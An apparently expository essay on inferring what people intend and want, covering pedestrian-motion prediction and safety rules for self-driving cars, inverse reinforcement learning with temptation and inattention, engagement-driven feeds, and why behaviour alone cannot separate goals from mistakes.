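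A better repair would be to add a second kind of pedestrian to the model, one who has the same goal but hasn't seen the car. Fisac and colleagues mention this possibility for drivers, who might be distracted, cautious or aggressive. Steady walking counts heavily against β = 0, which predicts wandering, but it can't rule out the distracted pedestrian, because she would approach the kerb in much the same way as an attentive one. If the software starts with a 10% chance that the woman hasn't seen the car, it will still have about 10% when she reaches the kerb. That is well above a 1% limit, so the car will slow down. It will also slow down for the nine in ten who would have stopped, though evidence from a pedestrian's head or hands could reduce those false alarms.

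### Planning for every possible move

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that no predictive model is perfect, since people can always move unexpectedly. Instead of predicting what a person will choose, a robot can stay out of her *reachable set*, which is every position she could physically get to in a given time. For someone who walks at up to 1 metre per second and can turn at any moment, the reachable set after *t* seconds is a circle with a radius of *t* metres.

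The reachable set does not depend on whether the person is drunk, distracted or looking for her keys. In Tempe, it would have included the car's lane well before the crash if the software had assumed a top speed at least as high as Herzberg's walking pace, because she reached that lane.

The circle of positions a person could reach grows quickly. The drone's test room was 3.66 metres square, and a person in the middle could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds. In that time the drone, at top speed, would travel 65 centimetres. So no plan extending beyond 2.6 seconds can guarantee that the drone avoids her.

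Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, developed a compromise, and Bajcsy's thesis contains a fuller version first published in 2020. The method uses the goal-directed model only to rule out very unlikely actions and treats the rest as equally possible, which gives a smaller reachable set. The software also computes how its estimate of the person's goal would change along each path, so a second step must be plausible given the first.

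The café walker shows why this is safer than an ordinary forecast. Suppose the cut-off is 2% and β is 2. The model keeps her steps forward, left and right. If it is confident that she is heading for the door, the only first step it drops is the one backwards. Each later step on her way to the café also passes, since the least likely of them still has about a 3% chance. Her whole route is therefore inside the set, although the software has no information about the café. An ordinary forecast multiplies those small chances together, which makes the probability that she goes there almost zero. At β = 5, however, her first step to the left has only a 0.5% chance, so the method would drop it too.

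Bajcsy tested the idea with a wheeled robot and a person who walked to a point midway between two goals on the robot's list. Using the ordinary Bayesian forecast, the robot kept predicting that the person would turn towards one of the goals, and it collided with the person. With the full reachable set, the robot swerved so widely that it left the test area. With the smaller set, it corrected its course early and passed safely. In simulations where the person's steps ranged from perfectly direct to random, the smaller set covered about 45% of the full one. This was roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecast covered, and the smaller set contained the person's real path much more reliably than the forecast did. The method is practical only with a short list of goals, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of goals.

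This method would not help the woman with the phone, because a model that heavily penalises collisions assigns a tiny probability to her stepping into the road, and the method discards outcomes with tiny probabilities.

### What a car may assume

Car makers have developed a different compromise, in which explicit rules set the limits on people's behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS defines mathematically what a self-driving car must do to be safe. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them, and that permit assertive driving but forbid aggressive driving.

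For example, the rule for following another car requires the car behind to leave enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes at a stated maximum rate. Suppose both are doing 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). The car behind takes one second to respond, might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the safe gap is 38 metres. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 52 metres. The rule therefore protects only against the worst case within limits that someone has chosen.

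Those limits let engineers prove properties of the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to show that cars following RSS do not collide longitudinally, meaning along the road. The proof does not cover a person who steps into the car's path from the side.

For other road users, much depends on the choice of limits. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, gives a minimum set of assumptions that developers should consider about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, such as how fast other people might be moving, how sharply they might speed up or turn, and how long they might take to respond. The standard does not specify values for these, so developers and regulators still have to decide what counts as foreseeable.

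A pedestrian who walks into the road while texting surely counts, as does someone crossing away from a crosswalk, since both are common. Assuming a maximum speed for pedestrians also has an advantage over listing their goals, because it covers everyone who moves no faster than that, for whatever reason. But a maximum of 2 metres per second would miss a child who runs at 4, and almost any maximum would miss the woman in San Francisco whom another car threw into a robotaxi's path. If the developers also assume that people stay on the pavement unless they are near a crossing, they repeat the assumption about goals that failed in Tempe.

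### When the robot has nowhere to go

A wider forecast leaves less space for the robot. In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner rates every path through a dense enough crowd as too risky, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. They argued that better forecasts of each person would not solve it, because a packed corridor may have no gap wide enough for the robot unless somebody moves aside.

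Lu and colleagues found that their robot was still too cautious around several people because its forecasts of where they might go filled most of the free space. They responded by having the robot treat people who were standing still as very unlikely to move off quickly. This freed up some room, but the assumption is risky for someone waiting at a kerb.

Cars would freeze too. A car at 30 mph needs about three seconds to stop with moderate braking, and a pedestrian can walk about 4 metres in that time. A car that had to stay clear of everyone's reachable set could never drive at 30 mph past people on a pavement within 4 metres of its lane.

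Trautman and Krause's own answer was to predict the robot and the people jointly, on the assumption that they will all make room for each other. People get through crowds this way, and it is probably the most important reply to the problem. Unfortunately, it relies on people making room, and distraction weakened that behaviour in the Tokyo walkway experiment. A robot that counts on people to step aside will get through a crowd more easily, but its predictions will be least accurate for people who haven't seen it.

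Bajcsy's thesis describes a system for driverless cars merging into traffic. The system assumes that the other driver will respond to the car, so it guards against fewer possible moves. It also checks whether the driver's actions fit that assumption, and if they don't, it goes back to guarding against every possible move. In one simulated merge, a version without the check caused a collision that the full system avoided. The method is the same as the drone's, except that it assumes cooperation instead of a goal. It also has the same weakness, because the other driver may give no sign of inattention until they fail to make room.

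Another approach is to guard against every possibility, but only for as long as necessary. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver who might go straight or turn. A planner that guarded against both possibilities the whole time finished 6.9 metres short of its goal on average. One that committed to a single prediction after a third of a second crashed in many of the runs in which it started out undecided or wrong about the driver. Their planner calculated the longest time it could take to identify the driver's intention, and guarded against both possibilities until then. Its closest distance to the other car averaged over half a metre, and it finished between 2.3 and 5.3 metres from its goal. But the calculation assumes that the driver has one of the two listed intentions.

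Engineers can also use past errors to set the width of the forecast, a method called *conformal prediction*. Suppose they have 999 recorded walks that the predictor did not train on. For each walk, they measure how far off the predictor's forecast was three seconds ahead, then sort the errors and take the 950th smallest. If that error is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new three-second forecast. The circle will contain the person at least 95% of the time, however bad the predictor is, as long as new walks resemble the recorded ones.

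The guarantee holds without any assumption about goals, but it applies to all walkers taken together. If one person in 450 turns round, the circle can miss everyone who turns round and still be right more than 99% of the time. Engineers could calibrate a separate circle for each group, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 recorded people per group, more than the number of children in the Toronto data. Some versions widen the circle after each miss, but that correction again comes too late for the miss that prompted it.

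The simplest reply is to slow down. A slower car can stop sooner, so it doesn't have to look as far ahead, and people's reachable sets stay small. At 15 mph, the same car needs about one and a half seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk only about 2 metres in that time. The car could then pass people a little over 2 metres from its lane without predicting what they will do.

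## Inferring what people want when they procrastinate or fail to notice things

Software that recommends articles or helps people plan their week has to work out what they want, mostly from their past behavior. That behavior is often misleading, because people put off work they want to finish, give in to temptations they would rather resist, and miss things they care about.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and then misses it. We would conclude that the student misjudged how long the paper would take, not that they like losing sleep and missing deadlines. But a noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random, so it can't distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Most of us would choose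 the first explanation, because we know that people tend to underestimate how long work will take.

A model can also predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out. The paper mentions someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that infers he values smoking will correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow, but software that uses this inference to help him might remind him to buy cigarettes.

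### How preferences reverse

People generally care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. The standard model, *exponential discounting*, multiplies the reward by the same fraction for every step of delay. *Hyperbolic discounting* instead divides it by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value falls steeply at first and then levels off.

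Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. With k = 1 and delays in days, the $110 is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

An exponential discounter never reverses its preferences this way, because an extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting that rules out such reversals, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* notes.

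The same reversal can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a doughnut gives a woman 10 points of pleasure at once and costs her 12 points one step later, when she regrets it. A vegetarian café gives her 2 points on arrival and 6 more one step later. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth −2 and the café 8. The doughnut shop is three steps up the street, and the café is two steps beyond it. With k = 1, the values change as she walks:

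| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 12/5 = 0.1, so she sets out for the café. One step from the doughnut shop, she still prefers the café. At the shop's door, the doughnut's pleasure is immediate and the regret is still a step away, so she goes in. She would walk on only if the café were worth much more to her. For example, a later benefit of 14 points instead of 6 would raise the café's value at the door to 4.17, which is enough to keep her walking.

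In procrastination, the unpleasant part comes first and the benefit later. *Partial Identifiability* has an example in which a person loses 1 point by buying a gym membership, loses 16 by exercising one step later, and gains 30 from the benefits of exercise one step after that. He discounts each amount by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. When he is deciding whether to join, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he buys the membership. Once he has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home.

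### What a method that assumes consistency concludes

An IRL method that assumes consistent preferences would infer that the woman prefers doughnuts. The shop is on the way to the café, so she takes the same route as someone who wanted a doughnut all along.

Suppose the method uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, ignores delays, and starts with two equally likely possibilities, that a doughnut is worth one point more to her than the café or one point less. After she goes into the doughnut shop once, the method assigns an 88% probability to her preferring doughnuts. After three visits the probability is 99.8%, even though the café is worth 10 points more to her. Lowering β to 0.5 only delays the mistake, and the probability then exceeds 99% after ten visits instead of three.

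The man with the gym membership pays for it and then goes home. The method assumes he is consistent, so it has to treat the purchase as a mistake or infer that he likes paying for gym memberships, and software that made the second inference might sign him up for another one.

### Adding temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by including people's mistakes in the model. They kept the Boltzmann formula but allowed the person to discount hyperbolically and to have false beliefs. Their software used Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and the randomness of their choices together.

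The model includes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* one assumes her preferences won't change, while a *sophisticated* one correctly predicts that she will give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues put both on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes the second doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

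In the lunch example, Beth's detour makes sense. On the five-step route to the café, she would end up with a doughnut, which is worth 0.1 to her at the start. A seven-step route that avoids the doughnut shop would be worth 2/8 + 6/9, or about 0.92. A method that assumed she was consistent would have to explain her longer walk as noise or a liking for walking.

The second doughnut shop also gives the software evidence it lacked when there was only one street. Alice could have reached the other branch sooner, so neither a simple wish for a doughnut nor a simple wish to eat at the café explains her route. The software infers that she is either behaving very randomly or naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could resist.

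A false belief could also explain Beth's long route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed. If Beth didn't know that, she may have gone there to buy noodles, then gone to the café as her second choice. The model keeps this possibility alongside the others because her route alone doesn't show which is correct.

In a third case, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's long route to the café. The model gives a 59% chance that this person prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise, so its predictions of future choices are very uncertain. The full model's inference is also uncertain, but three lunches provide little evidence.

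### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's judgements, because nobody can check what an imaginary diner really wants. They first showed 120 people the route of either Alice or Beth, after two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

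Other participants had seen no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They suggested a false belief, or a simple preference such as liking the second doughnut shop better, more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the routes only if the values of the café and the doughnut fall within a narrow range.

In the last test, 50 people judged the three lunches, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the match is weak evidence. For 50 yes-or-no answers, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, twice the margin they give, and even theirs includes a 50–50 split. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% of people choosing the café doesn't mean each was 54% sure.

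More importantly, about half of the judges chose the café. If people inferred preferences by counting visits, nearly everyone would have said doughnuts. Human judgement is still an imperfect standard, because the judges and the model's designers could share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues wanted later research to find an alternative.

Hyperbolic discounting may also be the wrong description of the mistake people make. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money gets stronger when the choices are more complicated, and that almost the same pattern appears in tasks that need similar calculations but involve no delay. An earlier version, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), suggested that even exponential discounters would make hyperbolic choices because of errors in these calculations.

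Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may therefore have found the comparison hard, and in that case software that corrected for temptation would misread them. This is a serious objection to estimating a person's impatience from money choices and applying the estimate elsewhere. The objection is weaker for choices about doughnuts and gym visits, because people often say that they gave in or put something off.

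A designer who adds biases to a model has to choose which ones to include, much as the designer of a path predictor has to list destinations. Even a correct list may not be enough, since *Partial Identifiability* proves that unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter generally don't determine what a consistent person with the same preferences would do.

### A driver who has not noticed the ice

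Unlike temptation, which changes how people weigh what they know, inattention changes what they take into account. An observer can easily mistake inattention for a preference. For example, a driver who keeps crossing ice without noticing it may seem not to mind it.

The simulated driver from Banerjee and colleagues, introduced in the first section, earns 100 points for reaching a destination. It loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car may slip and hit something.

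Before setting off, the driver forms a simplified picture of the road, called a *construal*, which includes some objects and leaves out others. The driver then plans the best route for that picture. Each picture gets a score:

score = how well its plan would work on the real road − number of objects included + bias

The bias raises or lowers a picture's score for each object of a given kind, such as ice, that the picture includes. The driver uses a picture with probability proportional to exp(score), so useful and simple pictures are the most likely.

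The software estimates the biases by finding the values that make the observed routes most probable. The data don't show which picture the driver had in mind, so the software adds up the probabilities over all of them. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with randomly chosen biases, each of whom made 125 drives across 25 toy roads. The software recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. Biases with larger potential consequences were generally harder to identify.

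As a rough calculation, suppose noticing a cone straight ahead saves the driver 9 points and including it in the mental picture deducts 1. An unbiased driver is then almost certain to notice it. A bias of −10 brings the total to −2 and lowers the chance of noticing the cone to 12%, which visibly changes the route. Noticing a parked car straight ahead saves about 200 points, because hitting it loses 100 and forfeits the 100 for arriving. A bias of −10, or even −50, makes almost no difference to whether the driver notices the car, so we can infer little about the bias from the route.

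This is a sensible account of a driver who is managing limited attention well. But like the Boltzmann formula, it treats the worst mistakes as the least likely. The woman who crosses the road while reading her phone has missed the most important object on the road. The attention model can describe her only by assigning her a bias strong enough to outweigh the harm of being hit, and her walk to the kerb gives the software little evidence of such a bias before she steps out.

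Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could imitate an inattentive driver by assuming unusual preferences. They recorded 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The IRL method had the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving over ice. It could also adjust the discount rate, the chance of a completely random action, and β.

Even the best imitation was poor. The original simulated driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, but the IRL version crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The IRL version also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. A driver who likes ice still allows for slipping when planning a route, while one who hasn't noticed the ice plans as if the road were dry. Banerjee and colleagues chose this road to show that IRL can fail, so we can't infer from the result how often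 it would.

They then used ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, including motorway merges and lane changes. A trained program drove one car and saw only one other vehicle at a time, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. About 12 minutes of driving was enough for the software to recover biases such as a tendency to notice approaching vehicles.

All the drivers whose biases the software estimated were simulated, and their attention worked exactly as the software assumed. They also kept the same picture of the road for the whole drive, whereas a real driver may look up and revise it. The results therefore show that the method can recover this kind of bias if people attend to the road in this way, but finding out whether they do would require a test on real drivers. The software was also given the drivers' true rewards. Inferring both what a driver wanted and what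 the driver had noticed from the same drives would be harder.

### Platforms that treat compulsion as preference

A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, even though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms can make the same mistake even if they want to please their users. Platforms can easily measure how long people stay, and they assume that people stay because they value what they see.

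In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. An item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. This gives two formulas for an average visit:

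items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the scrolling that continues after she has had enough. Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average and gains 1 point from each. As the platform makes its content more compulsive, her visits change as follows:

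| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

Up to the fourth row, her visits get steadily longer, and all the platform's evidence suggests that it is giving her what she wants. Then she decides that the visits aren't worth it and quits. If the platform can change only *p*, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves her with no net benefit.

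Better content can also make visits longer. If the platform kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* to 8/9, she would view nine items on average and gain 9 points. In the third row of the table, she also views nine items on average but gains only 1 point, so the length of her visits isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. A rise in *p* doesn't always leave her worse off either, because the content that is hardest to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, which can make up for the extra scrolling up to a point.

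In the model, the user eventually quits because the reflective side correctly predicts how long the impulsive side will keep scrolling. A naive user like Alice might instead return every evening, expecting to stay for five minutes, and the platform would never get the warning that a user's quitting provides.

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Evans and colleagues similarly count the café's undiscounted value as what the diner prefers. This seems right for a smoker who wants to quit. It is less obvious for someone who says he wants documentaries but watches comedies every night and enjoys them, because his plans may reflect the person he would like to be more than what he wants to watch.

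### What users do and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts from the feeds of each of 806 users. One set was the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's ranking, which predicted what people would engage with, and the other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

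Users said they liked the posts chosen by the ranking slightly more than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranking favoured posts that were angry or hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So engagement did contain some information about what people wanted, but the ranking barely improved on showing them the latest posts.

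Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's posts by what that user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents remained about as common as before. The test was limited because it had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. People may also report what they think they ought to want, so survey answers aren't a perfect guide either.

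In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X. They asked users about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted were weakly negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15).

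Replies may be part of the reason. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the software counts an angry reply as interest, it will show the person more posts like the one that angered them, and they may reply to those too. This explanation is plausible, but the data on individual users' engagement included only about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

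## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

A man takes the lift to his second-floor office every morning. He may like the lift, or he may want to take the stairs but give in to temptation every time. The methods in the previous section could interpret the behaviour of procrastinators and inattentive drivers because their designers had specified which mistakes to look for. Ideally, software could infer both what the man wants and what mistakes he makes from his behaviour alone.

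In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that observing an agent's behaviour, for however long, isn't enough to separate its goals from its mistakes. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce exactly what the person does.

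Suppose the man takes the lift when it is free, but takes the stairs on days when the building charges for it. If the stairs are always worth 0, each of these pairs fits him:

| Planner | Value of the lift | Value of paying the fee | Lift with no fee | Lift with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | +2 | −3 | +2, so he takes it | −1, so he takes the stairs |
| Picks the worst option | −2 | +3 | −2, so he takes it | +1, so he takes the stairs |
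| Adds 3 points for comfort, then picks the best | −1 | −3 | Feels like +2, so he takes it | Feels like −1, so he takes the stairs |
| Takes the lift only when it is free, whatever he wants | Anything | Anything | He takes it | He takes the stairs |

If someone locked the lift, a man who takes it because he gives in to comfort might be grateful, while a man who simply likes comfort would complain. It is absurd to suppose that a man longs to climb stairs and pay fees but picks the option he wants least every day, yet nothing in his behaviour is evidence against it.

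Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

### Why more observations do not help

In the café example, each step was more likely under one goal than another, so evidence accumulated, even if it favoured the wrong goal. But all four pairs in the table predict the man's choice with certainty, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same, even after a thousand mornings of observation.

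Observing new situations doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. The fee was a new situation, and the man who always picks the worst option fit the observed behaviour there too, because reversing both the planner and every reward leaves each choice unchanged. The ambiguity remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows in advance what the person would do in every possible situation.

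A robot that tried to help could therefore do a lot of harm. Suppose it has to send the man up by lift or stairs, and one is worth 1 point to him and the other −1, but it doesn't know which. Either choice could leave him 2 points worse off than the other. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, half the worst case. An earlier theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, shows that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the worst case.

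### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

We can turn a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour into a program for the behaviour itself by adding a line that runs the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A pair whose planner ignores the reward adds only a line or two to that program, so it is about as short as a pair can be. Another very short pair gives the man 1 point for doing whatever he does and has him always take the action with the highest immediate reward, which implies that he never makes mistakes.

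The pair we want probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of the man's choices are mistakes. Under the usual rule for turning length into probability, each extra bit halves the probability. If the pair we want needed only 20 more bits than the pair whose planner ignores reward, it would start out about a million times less probable, and no observation would change that.

The claim that the right pair is longer is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They point out that ideas about what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and that even one person's ideas can change after an argument. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but we can't tell from this evidence how much longer the pair would be.

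The problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs are enough to turn the right pair into one with exactly the opposite reward, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Someone would already have to know the right pair to invent a programming language that wrote it as a single symbol and took pages to write its reverse.

### What has to be assumed

It may still be possible to learn what people want, since we judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that, given a few of them, the rest could be inferred from data.

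Asking the man what he wants doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. His answer is one more piece of behaviour, and a man who always did the opposite of what he wanted would lie. We can reasonably believe him, but we are then assuming that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

The theorem also applies only to behaviour, and seeing how someone reaches a decision might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls his bet in both cases. We could tell which it was from her reasoning, provided we could read it and knew what each part referred to.

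*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes an attempt to learn people's biases from data. A neural network learned from simulated demonstrations how the demonstrator planned, while the software inferred the rewards. The researchers still had to assume that the demonstrator planned in the same way in every task. They also had to either know the reward in some tasks or assume that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

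Known rewards help because they rule out the perverse planner. Someone trying to win a game for points isn't picking the worst option, and if he plans the same way elsewhere, he isn't picking the worst option there either. But the researchers have to assume that he wants the points.

Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy hurt the inferences more than learning the planner helped them. *Human irrationality* describes the benefit as very limited. The experiment is discouraging for the use of neural networks as planners, though a more accurate network might do better.

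### When a small error stays small

Any assumption about people will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred reward.

A model can predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to a badly wrong inference about their goals. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single unknown taste determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person behaves as the model expects, with one exception. If they strongly prefer low numbers, they are also a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny band around 1 than the model assumes. An observer who relies on the model and sees them pick 1 will infer that they strongly prefer high numbers, which is as wrong as possible. The band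 can be so narrow that the model is still almost perfect overall.

Hong and colleagues accept that the example is contrived. If the band covers the top trillionth of the range, the person lands in it about once in 1,700 tries, so the observer has to be very unlucky as well as slightly wrong.

Their more encouraging result limits the error under certain conditions:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × average divergence between the model and the person

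The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, and is 0 when they match. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward.

Suppose a woman sets a thermostat to the temperature she wants, with random errors of about 1 degree, but also tends to set it 0.2 degrees too high. The model includes the random errors but not the tendency to overshoot. The divergence between the model and her actual behaviour is then 0.02 and *c* is 1, so the squared error in the model's estimate of the temperature she wants is at most 0.04, and the estimate is off by at most 0.2 degrees. With plenty of data, it is off by exactly that much. If she overshot by only 0.1 degrees, the model's error would halve.

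The main condition is that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, it never becomes more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception. On a small grid, going up is best when an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees someone go up, the reward could be in either range, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

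They also tested the idea in simulations. On small grids with lava, the demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the software had to infer the pad's position from how the demonstrator flew. In each case, small differences between the model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

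Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They didn't allow enough for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers fitted one policy to everyone's games. As they gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect player into that policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

This is encouraging, but the model was always moving straight towards the right answer. Real researchers may correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the inferred reward worse for a while. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best under the true model of the person, which sets aside the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their result is useful to someone who already has roughly the right planner.

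### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a person can differ from the standard models without causing a wrong inference, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard for a correct inference is that the same behaviour is best under both the inferred reward and the true one. Their stronger standard is that both rewards give the same ranking of every possible way of behaving.

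They examined three models of human behaviour. The first assumes that people act perfectly optimally, the second uses the Boltzmann formula, and the third, the maximum-entropy model, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

| Assumed model | Gets the best behaviour right if | Gets the full ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
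| Boltzmann | The best action is always the most likely one | At most β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | At most the size of the bonus is wrong |

The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates mistakes much better than the optimal one. Suppose a woman likes soup best for lunch, then salad, then pizza. She has soup on 50% of days, gives in to pizza on 40% and has salad on 10%. Software that uses the Boltzmann formula will correctly infer that soup is her favourite. But it will also infer that she prefers pizza to salad, so it will order the wrong lunch when the soup runs out. If she gave in to pizza on most days, it would infer that pizza was her favourite.

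None of the models can guarantee the right answer if the software is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world. Suppose a man takes 1 point now over 3 points two steps later because he halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. Software that assumes he keeps 90% of the value per step will infer that the later reward is worth less than about 1.23 points to him, since otherwise he would have waited. When acting for him, it will then always take the 1 point now, although at its own discount rate it should wait for the 3.

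Skalse and Abate require an exact match, but they expect a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct answer. Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the error in this case, but it is very loose. For a grid like theirs, with a true rate of 0.9 and an assumed rate of 0.98, the limit allows a divergence of 1,200, compared with 0.02 for the thermostat. Their experiments are better evidence that the error stays small.

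### Guessing β too high or too low

A wrong β is harmless with unlimited data because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. Software that assumes β = 2 infers that tea is worth 1 point more to him, and software that assumes β = 1 infers 2 points, but both rank tea first.

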